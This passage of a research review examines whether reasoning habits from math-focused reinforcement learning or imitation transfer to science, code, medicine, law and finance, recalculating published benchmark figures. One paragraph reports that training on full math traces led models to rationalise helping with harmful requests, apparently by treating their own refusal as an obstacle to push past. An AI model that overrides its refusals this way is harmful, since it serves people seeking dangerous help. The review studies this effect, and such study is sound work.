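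The link to recovery is weaker still. On the 16 problems that only the bonus-trained model solved, 3 of its 24 correct attempts contained a recovery motif, compared with 8 of its 488 failed ones. The rate is about eight times as high in the correct attempts, but it is based on only three traces. Individual backtracks were about as common in the correct attempts (0.46 per trace) as in all attempts at the same problems (0.43). Maniparambil and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic, not as causal proof for individual problems.

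### Does the reward have to depend on being right?

The puzzle study doesn't rule out some mundane explanations for a gain in mathematics, such as exposure to many logical problems or practice with an answer format. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tested several of these explanations with a different kind of puzzle. Their program generates a list of facts and rules about invented properties, and the model has to choose which of four statements follows from them. Because the properties are random strings, general knowledge doesn't help.

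The team trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles with proofs up to eight steps deep, then tested it on eight outside benchmarks in mathematics and science. They compared their normal training with three alternatives of matched size.

| Training | Accuracy on new logic puzzles | Average on the eight outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% |
| Reward for correct format only | 37.4% | 49.4% |
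| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on correct proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% |

The runs with format-only and random rewards used the same puzzles, model and algorithm as the successful run but did not produce its 6.3-point gain. Exposure to the puzzles, practice with the answer format and general side effects of reinforcement learning are therefore not enough to explain the gain, which required a reward for correct answers.

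The fine-tuned model clearly learned the logic puzzles, so a failure to learn them cannot explain its sharp drop elsewhere. It scored 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, where guessing would give 25%. A score that far below chance probably means the model failed to give a usable answer much of the time, so the 25-point drop likely overstates how much reasoning ability it lost.

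The proofs the fine-tuned model imitated were also very short, going straight to the conclusion with no failed searches. In correct answers to the logic puzzles, this model asserted 6.6 steps on average, compared with 50.5 for the model rewarded for correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to produce valid proofs without improving elsewhere, but it doesn't show that imitation can't transfer. Maniparambil and colleagues had their model imitate long traces that included searching, and its mathematics improved a great deal. The content of the imitated text probably matters more than the use of fine-tuning.

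None of these controls isolates a particular habit, because longer responses, better checking and more thorough case analysis all appeared together. Under the correctness reward, the model's responses grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600, while under the other two rewards they shrank.

The kind of puzzle also mattered. After about 100 training steps, puzzles with only "if–then" rules had raised the outside average by 2.3 points, and puzzles that also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all" had raised it by 6.3. A chain of simple rules mostly requires the model to keep going, whereas "or" requires it to consider alternatives, which is also useful in mathematics. With the richer puzzles, scores rose by about 13 points on two mathematics competitions and by about 4 on GPQA-Diamond and on a set of science questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This pattern is what one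 would expect if the training improved reasoning but didn't change the model's knowledge of scientific facts, although the tests also differ in how much room they leave for improvement.

### From mathematics outward

Far fewer studies follow habits in the other direction. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, come closest, although they measured skills instead of habits. They wrote and collected questions that each test mainly one of five skills:

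- calculation
- enumeration, or listing every case that fits the constraints
- simulation, or following a process through its steps
- fact retrieval, such as recalling a theorem that the question does not name
- diagnosis, or finding and correcting an error in a given piece of reasoning

The questions come from mathematics, science, coding and a fourth category of "non-reasoning" tasks, such as finding sources for an article or spotting a contradiction in a document. Each combination of skill and field has 50 to 200 questions, scored by accuracy, although the table of examples has none for non-reasoning calculation. A high diagnosis score shows that a model can find an error when told to look for one, but not that it checks its own work unprompted.

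The main comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, both trained only on mathematics. One learned through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and the other through fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. On a radar chart of skills, the reinforcement learning version's scores were fairly even, while the fine-tuned version's were uneven. On mathematics questions, the fine-tuned version scored below the base model in calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval. In a 4-billion-parameter pair, fine-tuning roughly tripled the mathematics score for diagnosis, or finding errors, apparently at the expense of enumeration and simulation, which fell below the base model's scores.

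On the non-reasoning tasks, the profile was again smoother after reinforcement learning, but neither kind of training helped much, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that absolute gains outside mathematics were limited. A smooth profile therefore doesn't by itself show that a model carried a new skill into another field, since a model that training had barely changed would also keep its existing skills in balance.

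The result is also provisional for other reasons. The paper presents most of these comparisons as charts without exact scores, so a reader cannot tell how large many of the differences are. The non-reasoning examples include writing a section of a web page, but the prompt asked for a single final answer, and it is unclear how the researchers used that answer to score such work as right or wrong. Fine-tuning also differed from reinforcement learning in more than its objective, because it used text from another model, and the kind of text again made a difference. The profile was rounder when the fine-tuning solutions contained long reasoning than when they were short, in physics as well as in mathematics.

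*Apriel-Reasoner* describes a model trained on mathematics, code, instruction following, logic puzzles and function calling, but classifies its reasoning steps only on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. With training, the share of verification steps rose from 5.3% to 8.1%, backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4% and subgoal setting from 0.5% to 1.4%, while steps that merely repeated earlier results fell from 21.4% to 14.2%. The training also penalised long responses, which may account for some of the drop in repetition. The results show that training on a mixture of fields can make habits more common in mathematics, but not whether it did so in the other fields.

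### When the habit arrives, does it do the same work?

Three worked examples from these studies show how much can depend on what a check consists of.

In one OlymMATH problem, the model has to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model derived a lower bound of 480. Its check showed that the expression could not reach 480, because one of the numbers would have to equal both 3.6 and 2.5, but the model gave 480 as its answer anyway. The bonus-trained model began with a worse guess, 784, but dropped it when a check failed and found the true minimum, about 482.

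Wang and colleagues describe the problem of counting the integers k between −500 and 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. Their untrained model found two candidates, then checked for others but only repeated its assumption that the quadratic must have a single root. It failed in all eight attempts. The trained model also considered cases where the quadratic has two roots but the logarithms are defined at only one of them. These cases add every negative k and bring the total to 501, which the trained model found in seven of eight attempts.

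The last example is about the angle between two lines in a tetrahedron. The bonus-trained model correctly calculated an obtuse angle, then backtracked repeatedly and recalculated it in other coordinate systems, each time with the same result. It reached the accepted answer only by recalling the convention that the angle between two lines is the acute one, which it supported with a false claim about the angle between the tetrahedron's edges. Recalculating could not have supplied that convention.

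The researchers picked these examples to illustrate their arguments, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs. To find out, someone would have to measure how well a model's checks separate right answers from wrong ones in each field, or prevent the model from checking in the new field and see whether accuracy falls. None of these teams did either, so their work doesn't show whether a model that learned to check on mathematics catches errors when it pauses over a date or a drug's side effects, or only gives a longer answer.

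## Training on mathematics alone: Qwen and Gemma tested in other fields

If reasoning habits learned on mathematics help elsewhere, training a model only on mathematics should improve its accuracy in other fields. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and reported broad gains from reinforcement learning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave nearly the same problems to that model and to one from Google's Gemma family, and the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests. The tests cover science, programming, planning and medicine, but not law or finance. Accuracy rises in some of these fields, but by much less than the headline figure suggests, and the rise depends heavily on the starting model.

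### One base model, two kinds of training

Huan and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model by reinforcement learning, using GRPO for 140 steps with a reward for correct answers. The larger Qwen3-32B solved the problems, and the team fine-tuned a second copy to imitate the solutions that ended in a correct answer.

| Test | What it involves | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
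|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| MATH-500 | Competition-style mathematics | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| ACPBench | Planning, multiple choice | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA | Healthcare specialists' exams | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
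| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval | Spotting made-up information | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

The two trained models did about equally well on science. Reinforcement learning improved performance in programming, while imitation reduced it. On the last three tests, which need little reasoning, the imitation model did far worse than the base model.

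HeadQA may be unsuited to showing any benefit from reasoning, so the small gain on it may not show that mathematics cannot teach medical facts. Cheng and colleagues scored the test by likelihood, comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. The model could not write anything before answering, so it had no chance to check its work. It is unclear whether Huan and colleagues let their models reason on this test. They report that the finished Qwen3-14B, which had far more training, scored 35.2% in its thinking mode, below the base model.

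### A transfer index inflated by one test

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with a number they call the Transferability Index. They first calculate a relative gain for each test:

relative gain = (trained score − base score) / base score

They then average the relative gains within each group of tests and compare the result with the average for mathematics:

index = 100 × average relative gain on the other tests / average relative gain on mathematics

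A value of 100% would mean that scores elsewhere grew by the same proportion as scores in mathematics. The paper reports a value of 79.6% for the reinforcement learning model on the group of benchmarks it calls "other reasoning" (GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA).

Applying the formula to the published scores gives an index of about 84%. The relative gains on the four mathematics tests (the two in the table, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench) average 176%. The gains on the other reasoning tests are 35%, 37%, 511% and 7%, which average 148%. The 511% comes from ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7%. Without that test, the second average drops to 26% and the index to about 15%.

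| Training | Index in the paper | Recalculated | Recalculated without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6% | 84% | 15% |
| Imitation of solutions written in thinking mode | 68.6% | 86% | −0.5% |
| Imitation of solutions written without thinking mode | 741.5% | 741.5% | −25% |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations. The 741.5% in the bottom row is so high because that model barely improved at mathematics, so the formula divides by a very small number. The 68.6% is also the imitation model's ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. The paper also gives the reinforcement learning model's average on these four tests as 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%.

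The base model's low score on ACPBench is probably a poor measure of its ability to plan, since Cheng and colleagues got 54.3% with the same base model. Most likely, the model did not give its answers in the format that the first team's scoring program expected. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a clear case of this problem. A base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it did not follow the answer template. Fine-tuning on other material taught it the template and raised the score to 55%.

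Applying the same formula to the scores that Cheng and colleagues published for their own Qwen runs gives an index of about 18% for reinforcement learning and 1% for imitation, close to the 15% and −0.5% in the table. This check includes ACPBench but omits OlympiadBench, which their study did not use. Reinforcement learning still looks better than imitation, but it raised scores in other fields by only about a sixth as much, proportionally, as in mathematics.

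Proportional gains exaggerate the contrast, because the base model's AIME scores were also very low. The model that Huan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gained an average of 26.2 percentage points on mathematics and 9.5 on science, programming and medicine.

They also calculated the index for more than a dozen published models, and those trained by reinforcement learning usually scored higher. Low starting scores distort this comparison too. A 1.5-billion-parameter model has an index of 104.5% on tests that need little reasoning, mainly because its CoQA score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% and its HaluEval score from 1.1% to 2.1%. Most of the models trained by imitation also started from versions that could already follow instructions, so their scores had further to fall.

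### Smaller changes, and words such as "But" and "So"

To explain why reinforcement learning did less damage, Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training had changed the model. They gave the model the same questions before and after training, reduced its internal activity at each layer to two dimensions, and calculated how far the average had moved. On mathematics, the distance was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation. On other reasoning tasks, it was 3.5 after reinforcement learning and 6.7 after imitation.

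This drift does not explain the results well. The two models' scores differed most on tasks that need little reasoning, yet their drift on those tasks was almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. Among the published models, one trained by imitation drifted by only 7.5 on such tasks but did worse on them than before, while one trained by reinforcement learning drifted by 64.8 and did better.

The team also had each trained model write answers and checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token. For the reinforcement learning model, a token's rank differed from its rank in the base model by about one place on average. In a word cloud of the tokens whose ranks shifted most on mathematics, connective words such as "But" and "So" stood out for the reinforcement learning model. The imitation model's words were much more varied.

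"But" often introduces a correction, so using it more may mean that the model corrected itself more often. However, the researchers did not count corrections, and the words came from answers to mathematics problems, so they are not evidence that a habit carried over to another field.

Two worked examples from the paper show that the same habit can be harmless in one task and very damaging in another. In a puzzle about imaginary creatures, ten treeks weigh as much as three squigs and one goolee, and two treeks and one goolee weigh as much as one squig. The task is to find how many treeks weigh as much as one squig. Both models found the correct answer, three. The imitation model reached it quickly but then looked for a mistake, solving the equations several more times before settling on the result.

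In the other example, the models had to repeat the request word for word and then write a resignation email. The reinforcement learning model wrote a usable email but also repeated a sentence it should have left out. The imitation model kept rereading the instructions, producing 3,120 repetitive tokens, and never wrote the email. Rechecking had carried over to a task with no calculation to check, and it prevented the model from finishing.

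### Why the imitation model did badly

Huan and colleagues originally credited reinforcement learning with helping mathematical skills transfer to other fields. The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference instead credits "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from text it has written itself. According to its abstract, on-policy training helps skills transfer whether the training signal comes from rewards or supervised learning.

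Another possible explanation is that the imitation run was too short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the same base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, their results resembled those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. After eight passes, scores in several other fields had recovered and exceeded the base model's.

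The researchers then trained the model to imitate different sets of texts. One set contained full reasoning traces, including failed attempts and checks. Another contained only the tidy solution from the end of each trace. A third contained full traces for the number game Countdown and no other mathematics.

| Test | Base model | Full mathematics traces | Tidy solutions only | Full Countdown traces |
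|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 95.1% | 82.4% | 91.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 55.1% | 40.3% | 43.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1% | 63.3% | 48.3% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 61.8% | 74.4% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 68.9% | 71.7% | 61.3% |

The Countdown column is some of the best evidence that a way of working can carry over to other fields. Countdown is a number game with no science in it, but training on it raised the science score by 8.9 points, about twice as much as training on tidy solutions to mathematics problems did. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on broad knowledge, the tidy solutions did better than Countdown. The experiment does not isolate the effect of checking or backtracking, because the Countdown traces also taught the model to write at length and in the style of a stronger model.

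Ren and colleagues found that the gains also depended on the starting model. Training on Countdown helped a smaller Qwen model less. It barely improved the mathematics of InternLM2.5-20B, which is a larger model from another family but had weaker scores at the start. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the full mathematics traces, it wrote long responses and gained little or nothing. They suggest that weak models copy the length of the reasoning without learning to use it.

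They also compared imitation with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. Imitation did better on all five reasoning tests, which makes it hard to argue that transfer requires reinforcement learning. The comparison does not show that imitation is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings.

Training on full mathematics traces increased harmful answers much more than training on tidy solutions did. Ren and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and used simple text rules to find responses in which a model made excuses for helping, such as claiming that the purpose was educational. These excuses appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on full traces, 31.0% after training on tidy solutions and 6.3% for the base model. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to persist through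 obstacles and had come to treat its own refusal as one.

### The same mathematics, a different model

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier project, using GRPO for 200 steps. Google had already trained the Gemma model to follow instructions.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
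| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| HeadQA | 36.1% | 37.0% | 39.2% | 38.7% |
| Science (questions on scientific knowledge) | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 32.5% |
| ToolUse (calling outside programs) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
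| CoQA | 11.8% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 78.6% |
| HaluEval | 35.8% | 29.1% | 61.2% | 60.2% |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Some of these changes, such as those on HeadQA, are too small to matter. Gemma gained only 2.5 points on AIME 2024, so it may have learned little that could transfer.

The models' different starting points may explain part of the contrast. On CoQA, training raised Qwen's score from 11.8% to 53.6%, about where Gemma began. Gemma could already give short, usable answers to questions about a passage, and Qwen may have learned to do this during its mathematics training. If so, some of Qwen's gains in other fields come more from practice in answering questions than from better reasoning.

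The Qwen results also weaken the earlier finding that reinforcement learning preserves general abilities. Huan and colleagues reported small gains on HaluEval and IFEval, whereas Cheng and colleagues found losses of more than six points on both. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was 15.1 points in the earlier study but 4.9 in the newer one, where imitation raised the score further than reinforcement learning did, to 56.1%. The teams trained for different lengths of time and tested their models differently, so the disagreement has no single obvious cause.

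Two of Qwen's new errors suggest what went wrong. One task asked for facts about axolotls and required a single call to an outside program. The base model made the call and stopped. The trained model made the same call, then generated an imaginary continuation of the conversation and called the program again, which the grader marked as wrong.

The other task was to decide whether an answer contained made-up information. The question was which magazine started first, Arthur's Magazine or First for Women, and the background text dated Arthur's Magazine to the 1840s. The base model correctly rejected the answer "First for Women", but the trained model accepted it, despite its extra practice at checking mathematics. The background text contained the relevant information, so the error cannot be due to a missing fact.

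### Fewer routes per question

To find out what training had changed, Cheng and colleagues compared what they call Qwen's reasoning routes before and after training. A route is the main idea behind a solution, such as simplifying an equation or testing every possibility. It differs from a habit such as checking work, which a model can do on any route.

The team took 240 questions from six tests in mathematics, science and programming, and collected 16 responses per question from each version of the model. An AI model described the method in each response and grouped the responses that used the same method, without being told which version had written them. Another AI model looked for labelling errors.

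The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). In one programming problem, the task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a certain distance apart. The base model tried three methods in its 16 responses. After training, the model used binary search, an efficient method, all 16 times.

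However, 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a route that did not appear among the base model's 16 responses to the same question. These routes may not have been new to the model, since a route the base model uses 5% of the time has about a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 responses from the base model would also include some that use routes missing from the first, and their share would be the right benchmark for the 12.7%.

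### A model of choosing and executing a strategy

Cheng and colleagues turn this observation into a mathematical model. To answer a question *x*, a language model first chooses a strategy *z* from a fixed list and then uses it to produce an answer *y*:

p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

A strategy is valid for a question if it can lead to a correct answer. The central result, Theorem 4.1, describes how training on some questions changes the choice of strategy on a new question *x′*. It depends on the overlap between the new question and each training question *xᵢ*:

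c(x′, xᵢ) = ⟨φ(x′), φ(xᵢ)⟩ / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

Here φ(x) is the list of numbers that represents a question inside the model. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two lists point in similar directions. After training for a time *t*,

p_t(z | x′) ∝ p_0(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [p_t(z | xᵢ) / p_0(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

where p_0 is the base model's probability and ∏ means multiplying over all training questions. If training doubles a strategy's probability on one training question, that question multiplies the strategy's weight on the new question by 2 if the overlap is 1, by about 1.4 if it is 0.5, and by 1 if it is 0. The weights are then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

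The theorem also gives the end point of training. For each strategy, add up the overlaps with all the training questions for which it is valid. Let *S* be the set of strategies with the highest total, and *M* the set of strategies that are valid for the new question. The probability of choosing a valid strategy is then

p_RL(M | x′) = p_0(S ∩ M | x′) / p_0(S | x′)

In words, the trained model uses only the strategies in *S* and keeps their original proportions.

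The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the representations φ stay fixed during training and that the probabilities come from a simple linear formula. It also assumes that the training questions do not overlap and that some setting of the parameters separates right answers from wrong ones on all of them. Finally, it assumes that training proceeds in infinitely small steps until nothing changes, with a penalty, shrinking towards zero, for departing from the base model. Real training changes the representations too, and these runs stopped long before that point.

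As an invented example of what the theorem implies, suppose a base model has three strategies for a certain kind of question, and mathematics training favours two of them: deriving the answer and going through cases. These two have a combined probability of 0.8 in the base model, so dividing each one's probability by 0.8 gives its probability after training.

| Strategy | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
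|---|---|---|
| Derive the answer | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Go through cases | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Recall a rule | 0.2 | 0 |

If the model always executes a valid strategy correctly, accuracy on a task that requires a derivation rises from 50% to 62.5%. On a task that requires recalling a rule, it falls from 20% to zero, even though the model still has the rule stored. On a task where either method works, accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%, although the model derives answers more often.

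Recall falls to zero only at the idealised end point of training. Suppose the model started with the same three probabilities on a training question as on the new question. Training on mathematics has so far cut recall on the training question from 0.2 to 0.04 and raised the other two probabilities in proportion. With an overlap of 0.5, recall on the new question would fall only to about 0.09.

A companion theorem shows that, in the same idealised setting, a model trained by imitation keeps only the strategies its teacher demonstrated most often on overlapping questions. If the teacher always went through cases, the student would always do so too, even where a derivation was better. This would help explain why imitation often damages other abilities. It might also explain why, after imitating Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on all 14 outside tests and Qwen on ten, since the teacher's methods were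 probably closer to those Qwen already used.

These results are compatible with the theory but do not test it directly, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps between real questions and use them to predict which tests would improve. Since the theory allows scores to move in either direction, it needs such predictions before it can be considered well supported.

### Adding abilities or reweighting existing ones

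Yue and colleagues found that base models can overtake their trained versions when both get many attempts. Researchers have since disagreed about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes testing this by giving both models the same large number of attempts at each problem. If the trained model solves problems that the base model doesn't, training has extended what it can do. Otherwise, training has mainly redistributed probability among solutions the base model could already produce.

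Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem. The table gives pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 63.1% | 63.7% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
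| BoxNet (moving boxes to their targets) | 34.0% | 51.0% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Most of the changes are small. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two of the 30 problems. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once, so the fall could easily be chance. The large gains are on BoxNet, a planning puzzle where both models initially solved few problems.

On GPQA-Diamond, training made the Qwen model more accurate on average but more consistently wrong on a few questions. On about one question in 40, the trained model never found the right option in 1,024 attempts, whereas the base model found it at least once on every question. Random guessing would almost certainly find the right option within that many attempts.

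After training on mathematics, Gemma solved more of the BoxNet problems at least once but became less reliable. Its accuracy with one attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It gained 1,011 correct responses on 14 problems it had not solved before, but lost 2,819 on the 16 it had already solved. On one of the newly solved problems, it went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749.

The BoxNet gains count as new ability by the test in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. But Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting strategies the model already has can produce the same pattern. Suppose the base model chooses the only working strategy once in 10,000 attempts, which gives it about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the strategy's probability to 1%, that chance rises to almost 100%. The problem would appear newly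 solvable, although the base model already had the strategy.

Reweighting can also make a model lose solutions it could previously find. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* describes a remedy that lets training change the model strongly only on problems the base model already solves reasonably often, and keeps it close to its original behaviour on the rest. In a test on 3,000 problems, this preserved rare solutions that ordinary GRPO lost.

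No finite number of attempts can prove that a base model lacks a strategy, so it may be impossible to settle whether an ability is "new". In practice, a rise from no successes to 749 is a new ability for anyone who uses the model. The distinction matters more for facts, because reweighting can change how often a model retrieves a stored fact but cannot add a missing one.

### Shared methods or general habits

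*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) is more optimistic about mathematics training, hypothesising that mathematics is a good place for a model to develop core reasoning skills that it can then adapt to other fields. The model first trains on mathematics, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, and then does reinforcement learning on a mixture that includes science, code and logic. The paper reports that the mathematics stage made useful behaviours more common, but that the full gains required both stages. Since the second stage trains on the other fields directly, this is evidence that mathematics is good preparation, but not that it is enough by itself.

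Training on other fields can also help mathematics more than training on mathematics helps those fields. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model gained about 20 points on MATH-500 whichever of four fields it trained on. Training on other fields also raised its science score somewhat, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it trained on those tasks. The similar gains in mathematics suggest that almost any reasoning practice brings out mathematics the model has already learned.

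If transfer depends on strategies, training should help most on tasks that call for the same method, even when the subject differs. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) tested this within mathematics. Models learned from problems that shared either a topic or a solution approach with the target problems. Sharing the approach helped more in all 40 comparisons across five base models, even though the problems that shared a topic were worded more like the targets. The result supports the strategy account, but only within mathematics.

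The theory of Cheng and colleagues does not rule out general habits. To derive accuracy on a new question, they assume that training does not change how the model executes each strategy on it. Checking a result is mostly part of execution, so this assumption excludes the effect that would make checking useful in another field. Ren and colleagues' gains from Countdown traces suggest that something in execution may also carry over, because a number game and a science question share few specific methods.

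The route labels could help separate better execution from strategy choice. If the trained model got more answers right than the base model when both used the same route on the same question, better execution would have to be part of the explanation, though it could have a cause other than checking. If accuracy on each route stayed the same and only the mix of routes changed, the gain would come from strategy choice.

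## Law, finance and medicine: eighteen trained models and three controlled runs

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested medicine as well as law and finance, which the mathematics-only runs had left out. They compared 18 published reasoning models with the models those had started from, then trained one small model in three separate runs, on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy questions respectively. They conclude that gains carry over between mathematics and code but not to law, finance or medicine, a more pessimistic conclusion than Huan and colleagues reached. The individual scores support the narrower claim that further training on mathematics did little for these fields in small models, most of which could already reason. Many of the largest rises and falls seem to reflect failures to answer in the expected format.

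### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues call reasoning structured when it follows deterministic logical steps and needs precise syntax, as in mathematics and code. Unstructured reasoning follows no fixed sequence of steps and tends to require broad knowledge, interpretation and tolerance for ambiguity or missing information, as in weighing conflicting evidence in a long legal document.

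This second category combines problems that need different remedies. A model may lack a fact, have to choose between two defensible readings, or only need to find the right line in a document. The five tests that represent unstructured reasoning vary in the same way. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, requires a lot of recall. In TabFact, the model must decide whether a statement agrees with a table included in the question. The other three are PubMedQA (biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe), LegalBench and FinBench. An average over all five cannot show which ability a model lacks.

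In the revised paper, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, the team tried to measure how far apart the fields are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through 1,470 questions from the tests, and GPT-4o labelled each step as, for example, planning, executing or verifying. The team then compared the mix of steps in each pair of fields using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type *i* in the two fields. The divergence is 0 when the two fields have the same mix of steps. If one field were 80% calculating and 20% checking, and the other 60% and 40%, it would be about 0.20.

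The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-heavy tests, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge-heavy tests, so mathematics and code are the most alike. The controlled runs show no large advantage for mathematics training over code training in law and medicine, though there should be one if similar steps made training transfer. The divergence is also the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why training would transfer one way and not the other.

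### Eighteen models before and after training

The team searched Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and narrowed 466 candidates to 12 whose training data was public. They added two recent models and later four larger ones. They ran each model and its starting model on 16 tests: four in mathematics, seven in code and the five knowledge-heavy ones. When a starting model had not been trained to follow instructions, the team tried two prompts and kept the better score to guard against format problems.

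On average, the trained models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 elsewhere. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-heavy tests.

That last figure combines widely varying results. Averaging each model's published scores on the five knowledge-heavy tests gives changes from −27 to +42 points for the 14 models trained on mathematics or code. The median change is −0.4 points, and 11 of the 14 moved by less than five points, so the finding of no transfer holds for most of them. The models that moved a lot have scores that a lack of knowledge could hardly explain, and some models also have such scores on mathematics and code.

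| Model (training field) | Test | Before | After | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-8B (mathematics and code) | TabFact | 64.2% | 7.1% | Guessing true or false gives 50% |
| Absolute Zero Coder 14B (code) | TabFact | 4.3% | 64.7% | As above |
| Fino1-8B (finance) | PubMedQA | 32.6% | 12.8% | Guessing among three answers gives 33% |
| Absolute Zero Coder 7B (code) | MBPP, easy programming | 0.5% | 76.8% | The starting model's 3B sibling scored 67.3% |
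| Eurus-2-7B (mathematics and code) | MATH-500 | 8.0% | 77.4% | The starting model scored 81.2% on GSM8K |

(The paper's text gives the PubMedQA scores as 3.26% and 1.28%, but its full results table has 32.6% and 12.8%, so the text has probably misplaced a decimal point.)

A model that scores 7.1% on a true-or-false test is most likely giving answers that the scoring program cannot read, or running out of space before it answers. Eurus-2 started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose scores depended heavily on the prompt format in tests by Liu and colleagues. Unreadable or unfinished answers exaggerate both some of the gains in mathematics and code and some of the losses in medicine and finance.

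The averages can also mislead because Hu and colleagues weight each test by its number of questions. They single out Absolute Zero Coder 7B as evidence that the training method itself prevents transfer, because it trained on almost no outside data and, they report, lost an average of 23.3 points outside code. Yet it improved on six of the nine tests outside code, and the unweighted average of its changes is a gain of about 14 points. The weighted average is negative mainly because its LegalBench score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%.

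Eight of the 18 models also got worse in the field they had trained on. They had no measurable gains to transfer, so their poor results in other fields are weak evidence about whether reasoning habits transfer.

### Three runs from one starting model

Published models differ in data, algorithm and settings. To control for those differences, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B three times with GRPO under the same settings, each time on 40,000 problems from a single field. Selected scores follow.

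| Test | Start | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge-heavy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| GSM8K | 74.7% | 78.9% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| MBPP | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| PubMedQA | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
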